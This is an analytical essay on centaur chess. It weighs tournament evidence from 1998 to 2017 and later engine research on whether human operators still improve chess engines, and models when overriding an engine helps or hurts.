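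One victory is enough to refute the claim that only a grandmaster could win such an event, but it cannot show that ZackS won because of its process. ZackS also differed from its opponents in preparation, hardware, software and luck, and Kasparov did not measure any team's process separately from its results. Explaining the win by a better process is circular if the win is the only evidence that the process was better. The phrase "weak human" is also misleading, because Cramton and Stephen had low ratings in ordinary chess but knew their openings and engines very well.

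Kasparov's 1998 match against Veselin Topalov is more direct evidence that engines reduce the value of ordinary chess skill, because the same two people had recently played without them. Kasparov had won a rapid match 4–0 a month earlier, but with engines he could only draw 3–3. He concluded that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. However, this comparison rests on only four games without engines and six with them.

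Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, made the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale. In 2017 they collected the results of centaur and engine tournaments from the PAL/CSS series and two other organisers, Infinity Chess and FICGS. They identified the players behind the aliases where they could, kept those who belonged to FIDE, the international chess federation, and added those players' ordinary tournament games from 2000 to 2017. The sample has 112 players from 39 national federations, with an average Elo rating slightly above 1800. Their engines averaged 3155.

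The main analysis estimates how a player's ordinary rating *R* changes the odds of each result. For wins, the model is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{win})}{P(\text{draw})} = \beta R + \text{other factors}$$

with a second equation of the same form for losses. The other factors include the opponent's rating, the colour of the pieces, the player's age and the year. The table converts the estimates of β into the effect of 200 extra rating points. A value of 1 means no effect.

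| Format | Games | Odds of a win rather than a draw | Odds of a loss rather than a draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 4,929 | × 2.6 | × 0.45 |
| Centaur | 905 | × 1.02 | × 0.84 |
| Engine | 122 | too imprecise | too imprecise |

A 200-point rating advantage makes a large difference in ordinary chess, but it had almost no effect on the odds of winning in centaur chess, and the contrast is much too large to be due to chance. One reason is that the engine removes most of the errors that separate strong players from weak ones. Krakowski and colleagues used Stockfish 10 to evaluate moves and found that unusually bad ones were 0.16 times as frequent in centaur games as in conventional games. Draws rose from 39% to 54%.

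Higher-rated operators still lost somewhat less often, however. Krakowski and colleagues call this effect negligible and put it at 0.01%, but that figure is for a single rating point. Over 183 points, the standard deviation they use for conventional chess, it comes to roughly 2 percentage points, compared with 16 in conventional games. In the 499 centaur games where they could also control for the engine's rating, 200 extra points for the human cut the odds of losing rather than drawing by about 27%. A separate Bayesian analysis favoured the conclusion that human ratings had no material effect. Even so, the estimates fit a small defensive benefit better than no benefit.

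The engine's own rating did not predict results either. The best engines were cheap or free, so most entrants could use one, and the remaining differences between engines were too small to decide many games. Engine strength still mattered, since a centaur with a very weak engine would lose.

A player's earlier performance in centaur tournaments did predict success. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure raised the chance of winning by 7.6 percentage points, and the result held when Krakowski and colleagues controlled for the number of centaur games a player had played. Players who had used more engines also lost less often, which fits ZackS's way of working better than Nielsen's.

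These differences between operators are the best evidence for Kasparov's idea, but past results measure process only indirectly. They also reflect anything else a player kept from one event to the next, such as a fast computer or a good opening book. The analysis did not control for hardware or compare centaurs with the same engines playing alone. The better operators may have added strength to their engines, or they may only have interfered less.

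Krakowski and colleagues also found no clear relationship between ordinary chess skill and centaur skill. But they tested whether individual players became better centaurs as their own ratings rose over time, which provides little evidence about whether a grandmaster makes a better operator than an amateur. Strong players gradually left the format, and the average rating of centaur players fell from 2462 in 2005 to 1928 in 2014. The main findings still held for 2005 to 2008, however, before most of that decline.

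The winners' backgrounds fit Kasparov's claim. Krakowski and colleagues found information on 12 of the 20 people who had won centaur or engine tournaments in their sample. Ten had studied computer science, data science or software engineering and worked in one of those fields. Only six had an official chess rating, and their average was 1994, well below master level. Information on the other eight winners could change this pattern. There are also no equivalent figures for the losers, and if most regular entrants worked with computers too, ten out of twelve would not be surprising.

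## When did the human stop helping?

The PAL/CSS series ended in 2008, when the best centaurs were probably still stronger than engines playing alone. Within about five years, people who followed the game were asking whether this was still true.

### Tyler Cowen's question in 2013

Tyler Cowen's book *Average Is Over* presented freestyle chess as an example of people and machines doing better together. In November 2013, he wrote in *What are humans still good for?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, that the example might soon be out of date. In games lasting 30 or 60 seconds, he wrote, humans had added nothing for some time. At 90 minutes per game, the best human-engine teams had been stronger than engines alone in about 2008, but by 2013 some players thought the human no longer contributed. At about a day per move, as in correspondence chess, people still seemed to help.

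Cowen described the possible end state as "zero marginal product", an economist's term for a worker who adds nothing to output. He allowed that the human's contribution could also become negative, since people make errors.

He expected engine progress to erode most of the operator's advantages. A stronger engine needs less help choosing which lines to examine or how much time to use, and it is harder to trap in the opening. Comparing engines that disagree might stay useful for longer, but the operator would have to search deeper to find a serious disagreement and would find it harder to decide which engine to trust. Players used to know that one program misjudged blocked pawns and another was better in endings, but such differences fade as engines approach perfect play.

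The evidence for a recent change was thin. Cowen cited Regan's study of move quality, but it covered games from 2005 to 2008. For anything later, he relied on a discussion among members of RybkaForum, a site for computer chess enthusiasts. He said the ideas needed more systematic testing.

### The Freestyle Battle of 2014

A test at almost exactly the disputed speed began three months later. The server Infinity Chess invited 30 experienced players to the Freestyle Battle 2014, in which everyone played everyone else with 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move. Before each round, players chose whether to enter their moves by hand, as centaurs, or let an engine play automatically.

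Nickel, who directed the tournament, published a tally after 18 of the 29 rounds. Centaurs had played 96 games against engines and led 53½ to 42½. The table breaks the games down by colour and opposing engine. Cryptic was a private engine that two entrants from Abu Dhabi used.

| | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Engine wins | Centaurs' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 55.7% |
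| Centaur had White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 64.8% |
| Centaur had Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44.0% |
| Against Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56.3% |
| Against Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50.0% |
| Against Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69.2% |
| Against Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50.0% |

The inverse Elo formula turns the overall score into a lead of

$$d = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{0.557}{0.443} \approx 40$$

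points. To find the uncertainty, let *W* be the number of wins, *D* the number of draws, *n* the number of games and *s* the average score. If the games are independent, the standard error of the score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{W + D/4}{n} - s^2\right)} \approx 0.031$$

A 95% interval for the score therefore runs from about 49.6% to 61.8%, or roughly zero to just over 80 Elo points. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the same few engines and opening books appeared in many of the games.

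The centaurs also had White more often, 54 games to 42, and White has an advantage because it moves first. The better estimate gives the two colours equal weight, which lowers the centaurs' score to 54.4%, a lead of about 30 points with an interval from about −10 to +70.

Nickel compared the results by colour and concluded that the centaurs' advantage lay mainly in the opening. The centaurs won 37% of their games with White, and the engines won 21% of theirs. With Black, both sides won 10% or less. These figures fit his explanation but don't establish it, because any stronger side would probably win most often with White.

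There is some direct evidence of preparation. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*, about the player who finished second, calls predictability a weakness of engines. Alcala knew that an entrant named Akhtar played automatically, and he had seen another player beat its French Defence in round 5. When he played Akhtar himself, he chose an early pawn advance because he thought it gave him better winning chances against an engine than the move he usually played.

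#### Hardware and playing mode

The engine Cryptic and the centaurs scored evenly over 30 games. Cryptic ran on machines with at least 16 processor cores, while the most common computers in the event had four. Against all the other engines, the centaurs led by about 58 points before any correction for colour. Thirty games are too few to show whether fast hardware had already made up for the missing human, since the difference between Cryptic's results and the other engines' could easily be due to chance.

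Part of the centaurs' 30-point lead may also have come from extra computing power. Participants usually had two computers for analysis, and a centaur could consult both during a game.

Some entrants played both as centaurs and with an engine alone. According to Nickel, 16 entrants always played as centaurs, and nine mainly did so but let an engine play when they had other obligations. Three engine players occasionally tried centaur play, and only two relied entirely on engines. This overlap makes the comparison fairer in one way, since some of the engine games used the same computers and opening books as the centaur games. But players chose when to be absent, so the modes were not randomly assigned.

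#### Mouse slips and the final result

Accidents during play are another reason for caution. In *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, Juan Molina (2014), who took part as Ozymandias, listed 15 of the tournament's 435 games that were affected by a mouse slip, a wrongly entered move, an engine bug or a similar accident. He thought the accident had clearly changed the result in five of them. One player moved his queen to the square next to the piece he meant to capture and lost a game he could probably have drawn. In the 96 games between centaurs and engines, changing one win to a draw would shift the estimated lead by almost 4 Elo points.

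It makes sense to leave out games with mouse slips when testing whether human judgement improves an engine's moves. But they should count when testing whether a team will score more points than its engine, because an engine playing alone doesn't use a mouse.

Anson Williams and his helpers, playing as Intagrand, won the event with 20½ points out of 29, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). Alcala scored 19½ and Uwe Märtens 19. The final table ranks players, many of whom had used both modes, so it doesn't show how the modes compared over the last 11 rounds.

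On this evidence, skilled operators were probably still helping a little at 90 minutes per game in early 2014. The estimate of 30 points is higher than the 22 points from the two PAL/CSS finals of 2006 and 2007, but both figures are too uncertain to show a trend. The forum members Cowen cited may have been right about some operators, but there is no sign in the tournament results that the best ones had become useless.

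### The Ultimate Challenge of 2017

Three years later, Zor, an entrant that played as an engine throughout, won the Ultimate Challenge. The tournament was held on the same server in April and May 2017, with about 80 entrants and $20,000 in prizes. The best-placed centaur was Roland del Rio of Germany, who played as Thomas A. Anderson and finished third.

Another engine player, Soloman, had tied for first place, and tie-breaks decided the order at the top. In *$20,000 ICUC* (Ozymandias), a forum thread about the event, Del Rio complained that he was third only because of the tie-break. His first-round opponent had quit the tournament right after that round, which lowered his tie-break score.

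Molina tried to estimate how well everyone had really played. In another thread, Ozymandias, in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, he left out forfeits and disconnections, and he changed wins that followed from blunders into draws unless the win was already clear. He then calculated performance ratings, which estimate a player's strength from their score and the ratings of their opponents. These were the leaders after 20 rounds among players with at least 15 games in one mode:

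| Player | Mode | Adjusted score | Draws | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zor | engine | 11½ of 20 | 85% | 2600 |
| Soloman | engine | 11½ of 20 | 85% | 2594 |
| Thomas A. Anderson | centaur | 11 of 20 | 90% | 2589 |
| EtaoinShrdlu | centaur | 11 of 20 | 90% | 2588 |
| Regina_H.Milch | centaur | 10½ of 19 | 89% | 2587 |
| Deepthroat | centaur | 11 of 20 | 90% | 2578 |

Zor and del Rio are 11 points apart, but each rating is based on 20 games and has a margin of error of about 50 points. Zor was also lucky in its opponents. At an earlier stage, Molina noted that it was the only leader to have met two players rated more than 200 points below it. The second of them played the same losing opening as the first until move 26.

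#### Who counted as a centaur

The labels were also unreliable. Molina compared the times of individual moves with the server's records and found eight mistakes. Five players had played by hand in games without a centaur label, and three had let an engine play in games labelled as centaur games. He corrected these mistakes before compiling the list, but there may have been others. He later said the organisers had responded by deleting all the centaur labels from their database.

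Twenty-five players appear in his corrected list under both modes, so unlike the earlier tournaments, it allows the same person's results to be compared with and without human intervention, probably with much the same equipment. Most of them had only a few games in one of the modes, but seven had at least six games in each. Three of the seven had higher performance ratings as centaurs and four as engines. On average, they were 4 points lower as centaurs, with a margin of error of about 40.

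The individual differences range from 64 points better as a centaur to 85 points worse. With so few decisive games, this spread is mostly noise. In a run of 12 games, turning one draw into a win adds roughly 30 points. The strongest centaurs rarely or never changed mode, so they aren't among these seven players. The seven players' results suggest that an ordinary entrant gained little or nothing by intervening, but they don't rule out a small benefit for an expert.

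#### What the draws did to the margin

In 2014, 61% of the games between centaurs and engines ended in draws. Ozymandias put the draw rate in the Ultimate Challenge at 89%. Draw rates this high would shrink any rating lead.

If centaurs still won 24 games for every 13 they lost, as in 2014, but 89% of games were drawn, their score would fall from 55.7% to about 51.6%, and their lead from 40 rating points to 11. Establishing a lead that small would take around 400 games between centaurs and engines. The whole Ultimate Challenge had 781 games, including those between two engines or two centaurs.

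Better opening books probably account for some of the extra draws. Thomas Zipproth, who developed the widely used Cerebellum book, wrote in Ozymandias's thread that he had noticed a change about a year and a half earlier, or around the end of 2015. Until then, some openings stayed difficult for Black however much he analysed them. Now he could find a defence in almost every problematic position by calculating more lines and adding them to the book. The exceptions were mainly very closed positions and some endings.

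Molina's statistics in Ozymandias's thread support this. He examined more than half a million games from two servers over the previous year, mostly between engines. Black scored so well with the Marshall Attack, in which Black gives up a pawn for active play, that White players were avoiding the opening that leads to it. When it was played, 91% of games ended in draws. If centaurs' edge in 2014 came mainly from the opening, as Nickel thought, opening books that gave Black a reliable draw would have removed much of it.

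#### What the participants concluded

The players disagreed. Jef Kaan, a correspondence player, said he did better as a centaur. He used his own opening analysis, and at critical points he picked an aggressive move from the engines' suggestions. Molina answered in Ozymandias's thread that centaurs played better, but that the difference was now negligible and the choice of mode was "more a question of style than one of strength". He pointed out that the top two players by performance were centaurs, so his final ranking put them ahead of the official winner. He also examined Kaan's two wins and thought the opponent's poor opening book had nearly decided one of them in advance.

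Zipproth thought book errors and a small group of weak entrants accounted for most of the decisive games. Some of the weakest entrants had played mainly as centaurs, so an average over all centaurs would be a poor measure of the best ones.

Patrik Schoupal, one of the most successful centaurs, took the most pessimistic view. Schoupal, who played as EtaoinShrdlu and had finished third in a PAL/CSS tournament ten years earlier, wrote in Ozymandias's thread that engines could now draw without help and that a human could no longer suggest anything they hadn't already found. Del Rio replied that he had enjoyed Schoupal's games because they contained good moves that were not the engines' first choices. They could both be right, since overriding the engine can make a game more interesting even if it still ends in a draw.

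Schoupal's opinion deserves weight because he had no obvious reason to play down his own skill. But he was judging from experience, and an operator can't tell from a drawn game whether the engine would have drawn it alone.

### Kasparov, Branwen and the dispute over dates

Kasparov gave a very different answer while the Ultimate Challenge was still in progress. When Cowen (2017) asked in *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* whether a human with a set of programs was still better than the strongest program alone, Kasparov replied, "There's no doubt about it." He added that it depended on the operator, and said that he was a very good chess player but not a very good operator.

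Kasparov weakened his claim when Cowen questioned him. Cowen named a specific opponent, Rybka Cluster, a version of Rybka that ran on many computers at once, and Kasparov said that he would "probably" bet on a good operator with two or three machines. But Rybka was no longer a leading engine in 2017, and Nickel had described it as out of fashion three years earlier. A team using current engines might beat it even if the human contributed nothing.

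Kasparov cited no tournament results and argued from his older idea about the value of a better process. He may also have been overconfident about chess engines in general. In the same conversation, he gave Carlsen a "decent chance", though less than even, of winning at least one game out of ten against a computer if losses didn't matter. Cowen said he would bet on the computer.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, took the opposite position in December 2018. He wrote that the centaur era in chess had "lasted barely a decade", in a comment reposted in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018). He thought it would have been even shorter if researchers had kept working seriously on computer chess after Deep Blue or if centaur tournaments had continued.

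Branwen gave no scores and no starting date for the decade, and whether the figure is right depends on that date. If the decade began with Kasparov's first advanced chess match in 1998, it would end in 2008, before the Freestyle Battle, in which centaurs still had the better results. Starting from the first large freestyle tournament in 2005 fits the surviving results much better, since the decade would then end in 2015. Branwen was also a little harsh in saying that the tournaments had stopped "a while ago", since the Ultimate Challenge had finished only 19 months before.

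Branwen thought that a human could have helped a strong program at the board game Go for a year at most. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. It lost the fourth game after misjudging the position, an error Branwen called a delusion. A top professional might have spotted such errors, so he was willing to assume that a human could have contributed to that version's play. By May 2017 a later version, Master, had beaten the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in all three of their games. Branwen thought that a human partner would only have made Master play worse. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, surpassed Master later that year.

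This argument is plausible but indirect. Branwen inferred from the gap in strength between humans and programs that humans could no longer help, and cited no games between AlphaGo with a human partner and AlphaGo alone. In chess, the same inference would have given too early a date. Engines were already beating top grandmasters in 2005 and 2006, yet centaurs kept winning freestyle tournaments. A partner who is much weaker overall can still recognise a particular kind of mistake. By 2017 the gap in Go may have been too large for that, but nobody demonstrated it.

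For games of about 90 minutes, the results favour a date later than Cowen's forum members suggested and earlier than Kasparov believed. Good centaurs probably still had an edge in early 2014. By the spring of 2017, any remaining edge was too small to show up in a tournament. Many operators may have stopped helping between those dates, and Zipproth's account of opening books makes the end of 2015 a reasonable guess. The best operators may have stopped helping later, since a real lead of 10 points in 2017 would have looked much the same as no lead.

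### Little evidence after 2017

Large freestyle events ended around the time they would have been most informative. Schoupal wrote after the Ultimate Challenge that he might not play again because the joy had gone. Del Rio said that losing players like Schoupal would reduce his own motivation. Molina estimated in Ozymandias's thread that only a few hundred people in the world had the hobby. Infinity Chess, which had hosted the 2014 and 2017 tournaments, later suspended its server.

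By then, draws were also common in fast engine games. In an August 2017 engine tournament on Infinity Chess, played at 12 minutes per game plus one second per move, more than 90% of games were drawn. Ozymandias thought it was the first tournament in its series to pass that mark. A new freestyle event from the normal starting position would have needed far more games than earlier events to detect a human contribution. Participants discussed using less balanced openings to produce more wins, but the organisers had not adopted the idea at the time.

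Without tournaments, later statements are hard to check. In Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), Cowen wrote that engines had been too strong for the centaur strategy "for years", but he gave no date and cited no games. He described the human's old job mainly as deciding which program to follow when programs disagreed, the advantage he had predicted in 2013 would last longest.

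Programs had begun to do this job themselves. Cowen quoted a *Wired* article about a system that Tom Zahavy and colleagues had built from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. It combined up to ten decision-making systems, each trained to play differently, and switched to another when one approach failed. The combined system beat AlphaZero alone, both at playing chess and at solving puzzles designed to confuse chess computers. Different engines could therefore still gain from working together without a person to choose between them. But Zahavy's team compared only programs, so the result doesn't show whether a skilled operator would have chosen better.

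## Why can a human make a strong engine play worse?

An operator who plays the engine's first choice on every move should do about as well as the engine alone, so the presence of a human doesn't by itself explain a negative centaur margin. The obvious cause is a bad override, in which the operator rejects a good move and plays a worse one. Running an engine by hand also takes time and attention, which can lose points even if the operator never overrides the engine.

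### A simple model of overrides

Suppose every move is either good or a mistake, and the engine's first choice is a mistake with probability *e*. When it is a mistake, the operator replaces it with a good move with probability *t*. When it is good, the operator replaces it with a mistake with probability *f*. If all mistakes are equally costly, the operator's net gain per move, counted in mistakes avoided, is

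$$G = e\,t - (1-e)\,f$$

This model is only an illustration, and its values are invented because nobody has measured *t* or *f* for real operators. If *t* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.02, the operator catches half of the engine's mistakes and spoils one good move in 50.

| Engine's mistakes (*e*) | Corrected per 100 moves | Introduced per 100 moves | Net gain per move | Share of these overrides that help |
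|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0 | 1.8 | +0.032 | 74% |
| 3.8% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.015 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 2.0 | −0.019 | 2% |

The sign changes at *e* = *f*/(*t* + *f*), or about 3.8%. The operator is equally skilled in every row, but a better engine leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more good moves to spoil. At an error rate of 10% there are nine good moves for every mistake, and at 1% there are 99. For the same reason, most positive results from a fairly accurate test for a rare disease are false alarms.

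In practice *t* probably falls as well, because the mistakes that remain in a strong engine are harder for a person to recognise. If the operator catches only a tenth of them when *e* is 1%, the net gain drops from −0.015 to −0.019. It can't fall much further, because the operator only does damage through bad overrides, and even with a perfect engine the loss from those would be *f*, or 0.02 per move.

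An operator can respond by overriding less often. If the engine errs on 1% of moves, an operator who still catches half the mistakes breaks even by spoiling only one good move in 200. One way to approach that rate is to intervene only where the engine is known to be unreliable. Suppose the engine is wrong 10% of the time in a type of position that makes up 5% of all positions, and its overall error rate is still 1%. Overriding it only in those positions gains 0.032 × 0.05 = 0.0016 per move, or one mistake avoided in about 16 games of 40 moves. Dagh Nielsen did something like this when he distrusted Rybka's scores for distant pawn endings. Whether overriding helps therefore depends on the engine's error rate in the positions where the operator intervenes, which may be much higher than its average.

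### Not all mistakes matter equally

Some mistakes lose the game and others make no difference. If correcting an engine's mistake gains *B* points on average and introducing a new one costs *C*, the formula becomes

$$G = e\,t\,B - (1-e)\,f\,C$$

At an error rate of 1%, the operator in the example now breaks even if *B* is about four times *C*. At 0.1%, *B* has to be 40 times *C*. A human could therefore make many more bad overrides than good ones and still help, as long as the bad ones were minor and the good ones saved or won games.

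In Ozymandias's thread about the 2017 Ultimate Challenge, Nelson Hernandez distinguished optimal moves from moves that are less efficient but don't change the outcome, and from moves that turn a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. Only the last kind affects the score against perfect play. If the starting position is a draw, as strong players generally believe, neither side can win unless the opponent makes such a mistake.

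This gives a rough way to estimate *e* from tournament results. In the 2014 games between centaurs and engines, the engines lost 24 of 96. If a game lasts 50 moves, they made at least one result-changing mistake per 200 moves. In the 2017 Ultimate Challenge, where 89% of games were drawn, the average entrant lost about 5.5% of its games, or at least one such mistake per 900 moves. The true rates are higher because some mistakes go unpunished. The 2017 figure also mixes engines with centaurs.

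At those minimum rates, an operator who catches half of the engine's result-changing mistakes makes the results worse overall by introducing more than one such mistake in about eight games in 2014, or in about 36 games in 2017. Catching half is a generous assumption, because many of the engine's mistakes would have been too deep for the operator to see.

In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had two copies of Stockfish set to a rating of 1500 play each other, and let a copy set to 3190 choose a limited number of White's moves. Each result is an average over a million games. One strong move at a random moment left White's score at 0.512, about the same as with no help, and five at random moments raised it only to 0.585.

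The timing of the help made a large difference. In Keren's best method, the helper estimated how much a strong move now would add to the final score, and stepped in only when this exceeded the expected gain from waiting by a tuned margin. One move timed this way raised the score to 0.705, equivalent to a lead of about 150 Elo points, and two raised it to 0.822.

A few good overrides could therefore be worth a lot, but the helper in Keren's experiment had a much easier task than an operator in centaur chess. The players were weak enough to make frequent large mistakes, and the helper was strong enough to calculate what each correction was worth. An operator has to judge an engine far stronger than themselves. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, also found that the valuable decisions in simulated human-engine teams were few and hard to identify.

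A bad override can also do more damage because of the engine's earlier choices. An engine may choose a line that works only if its side follows up with several exact moves, because it evaluates the line as if it will play those moves itself. An operator who enters such a line and then overrides the engine may lose at once, even if the same inaccuracy would have been harmless in a safer line. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) reports a related problem in collaborative forms of chess. Engines designed to play near-optimal moves were poor partners for weaker engines because they made no allowance for a partner's later play. Programs trained to make that allowance did better in these games, though they were weaker at ordinary chess. A centaur's operator can avoid the problem by continuing to follow the engine, so it mainly affects people who override only some of the time.

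### The costs of operating by hand

The model so far leaves out the drawbacks of consulting the human, several of which Nickel listed. Centaurs spent time entering moves and managing the analysis, made input errors, and misread what the engines showed them. Sharing the work among several people could help, but coordinating them took time and required a team that worked well together.

An automatic engine can gain time during the opening. If each move adds 15 seconds to the clock, an engine that plays 25 moves instantly from its book gains about six minutes, while a centaur that takes 15 seconds over each of those moves gains nothing. The difference is small compared with a starting allowance of 90 minutes, though it may matter more if the game comes down to a time scramble.

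An engine playing alone also searches during the opponent's turn. It predicts the opponent's reply, searches the resulting position, and can answer at once if the prediction was right. A centaur's engine can do the same unless the operator is using the same computer to explore a different line.

Interrupting a search can itself make an engine play worse. Nickel wrote that uninterrupted engines sometimes found key moves that centaurs had underestimated or overlooked, as Stockfish might have done when Erdogan Günes missed a winning check.

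#### The price of asking for alternatives

An operator who wants to choose between moves can ask the engine to list several, with a continuation for each. Evaluating the extra moves properly takes computing time away from the best one. *Useful data*, a page of test results from the Stockfish project, gives the cost for Stockfish 15.1:

| Moves listed | Change in Elo |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −97 |
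| 3 | −157 |
| 4 | −199 |
| 5 | −235 |

For this reason, the developers recommend in the Stockfish FAQ that users list only one move. The test games were very fast, at 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, and began from unbalanced openings that produce more wins. The loss of strength would probably be much smaller in a slow game from the normal starting position. But an operator who always asked for three moves and then played the first would be weakening the engine to get information they didn't use.

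Analyzing the alternatives on a second computer, as Nielsen did, solves most of this problem. But the human and engine should then be compared with an engine that runs on both computers without a human.

#### Slips

Seven of the 15 accidents Molina lists from the Freestyle Battle were mouse slips or wrongly entered moves. The event had 435 games, or 870 sides, and Nickel put the share of centaurs in the field at about 83%, which makes roughly 720 centaur sides. If each of the seven slips lost a centaur half a point, a rough estimate is that slips lowered centaurs' scores by an average of 0.005 points per game, or a little over 3 Elo points.

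Some of the other cases were also human errors. One player resigned under time pressure because he thought he had blundered, although his position was only slightly worse. Another lost an ending that was a draw according to a tablebase, a database of perfectly solved endings. Automatic play also had accidents. Molina's list includes two engine bugs and a terrible opening move by Stockfish that nobody could reproduce.

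A loss of 3 Elo points is small next to the centaurs' estimated lead of 30 in 2014, but it matters much more if the lead is 10 or less, as it may have been in 2017. After the Ultimate Challenge, Thomas Zipproth, the developer of the Cerebellum opening book, warned in another part of Ozymandias's thread that with so many draws, players had to avoid slips and disconnections, "because otherwise these errors will dominate the engine results".

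### Engines that need less correction

While these drawbacks stayed much the same, software took over the work that was supposed to make up for them. Neural networks now supply much of the positional judgement that used to come from the operator, and they are still improving. *Chessformer* (2026) compares two networks of nearly equal size in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. One is an older design with 195 million parameters, and the other is a new design with 191 million. Over 2,000 games at three time limits, the new network consistently added more than 100 Elo points. With networks of the new type, Leela also beat Stockfish in several online tournaments.

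Some engine changes address weaknesses that operators used to exploit, though an Elo gain does not show how many mistakes of each kind have disappeared. Zipproth named fortresses among the few positions that still defeated his method in 2017. In a fortress, the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side cannot break, and an engine may keep reporting a large advantage even though the game is a draw. A person can often see that the stronger side is making no progress. The developers of Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, say that it evaluates fortresses and detects stalemates significantly better than earlier versions. It adjusts its evaluations during the search when it finds a pattern of errors in them.

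Faster searching has also made the operator's skill at choosing lines for the engine to examine less valuable. In the Günes game, entering four half-moves by hand helped Stockfish find the winning idea roughly six times sooner. According to the Stockfish 17 release notes, upgrading from version 14 lets a user analyse games at least six times faster at about the same quality. The upgrade helps on every move, while entering moves by hand helps only when the operator thinks of the right line.

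Developers also improve engines on a much larger scale than an operator can. *Chessformer* notes that the Stockfish project tests more than 10,000 possible changes a year on thousands of processor cores. An operator who discovers a flaw during a tournament can exploit it for a few games, but once developers know about it, they can try to fix it for everyone.

### Opening preparation without a person

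Opening preparation was probably the centaurs' main advantage in 2014, and it was also one of the easier tasks to automate. *Faq*, a page on Zipproth's website, explains how Cerebellum automated it. The July 2016 release contained about 4.4 million positions, most of them common in games between engines or between humans. An engine first analysed each position separately. Cerebellum then recalculated the scores, giving each position the value of its best successor. If deeper analysis showed that a line failed on move 20, the scores of the moves leading there changed, and so could the recommendation on move 8.

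Zipproth combined the book with Stockfish in a free program called Brainfish, which kept only the best one or two moves for each position. An operator could therefore download an enormous amount of preparation and let the program play without having to make any decisions.

Early tests were less impressive than this suggests. In *Brainfish, a new concept of a chess engine*, a forum thread from 2016, Molina quoted a 1,000-game match in which Brainfish scored 47.7%, putting it 16 Elo points behind a version of Stockfish that used an eight-move book of grandmaster openings. Zipproth replied that the grandmaster book led to such varied positions that his library lacked most of them. Another member, Dann Corbit, found the near-equality remarkable because people had once told him that automatic books would never compete with human ones. Molina pointed out that engines might have checked the grandmaster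 book extensively, so the match was not a clean comparison of human and machine preparation.

*Search-Based Opening Book Construction* reports a more favourable result. Its strongest automatic book took 12 days of processor time to build. In 1,000-game matches against the same opposition, White scored 64 Elo points higher with this book than with an earlier one. One forum member found this unsurprising, since a larger book lets an engine play more moves it has already analysed. Neither test compared an automatic book with a leading centaur's private preparation, but Zipproth's experience a year later suggests that such preparation had become much harder to turn into wins.

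Software could also copy some of the preparation against particular opponents. Zipproth described a strategy of repeating lines that had won before, hoping that opponents would repeat their mistakes. He said this worked surprisingly often in the Ultimate Challenge, and he had started to add such statistics to Cerebellum. A book of this kind can work without any theory about what the opponent is thinking, as long as the opponent hasn't updated their own book.

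### Programs that choose between players

Cowen's 2024 post on Marginal Revolution suggested that programs had also taken over the choice between engines. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), the paper behind the *Wired* article he quoted, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues report a more limited result. They trained a version of AlphaZero that contains ten players. The players share one neural network, and an extra input identifies which of them is to move.

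One of them, player 0, learned only from the results of its games. The other nine also received a reward for playing differently. Let $\psi^i$ describe where player *i*'s pieces stand on average, let $\psi^j$ be the same for the most similar other player, and let $\phi$ describe the current position. The extra reward was

$$r_i = \left(1 - \left(\frac{\lVert\psi^i-\psi^j\rVert}{\ell_0}\right)^3\right)\phi\cdot(\psi^i-\psi^j)$$

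where $\ell_0$ is a chosen distance. When two players are closer than this, the reward pushes them apart. Beyond it, the sign changes and pulls them back together, so that they don't become different by playing badly. The resulting players preferred different openings and pawn structures.

Zahavy and colleagues then matched the team against an ordinary AlphaZero that had trained on the same number of games. Each side played both colours from 74 openings, and the researchers repeated these match games 500 times.

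| Who played for the team | Score | Elo lead over AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Player 0 in every game | 54.25% | +29.6 |
| A player chosen for each opening | 57.18% | +50.3 |
| The best player chosen in hindsight | 58.6% | +60.3 |

More than half of the 50-point gain came from player 0 being stronger than AlphaZero, perhaps because it had trained against more varied opponents. The program's rule for choosing a player for each opening added about 21 points, while a perfect choice would have added 31. Under these conditions, even an ideal human selector could have improved on the program by only about 10 points.

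However, each player had only about a tenth of a second per move, and the grandmaster Matthew Sadler had chosen openings that strongly favoured one side, to reduce draws. Both conditions could make the gains larger than in a slow game from the normal starting position.

The program also chose a player before the game began, not during it as operators used to do with engines. It based the choice on how each player had scored in other games from the same opening against the same opponent. When Zahavy and colleagues tried switching between players within a single search, the results were poor. The *Wired* description of a program that switches to another approach when one gets stuck does not fit these matches well.

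Chess puzzles were a closer test of the operator's old job. All ten players analysed each position, and a rule chose one answer from their search results without knowing the solution. On a set of 200 puzzles that computer chess enthusiasts had collected because engines found them difficult, the team's solve rate was 9 percentage points higher than player 0's. But in nearly 16% of those puzzles, at least one player had the right answer and the rule chose a wrong one. The gains on the other four sets were much smaller, and on one of them the team did slightly worse than player 0.

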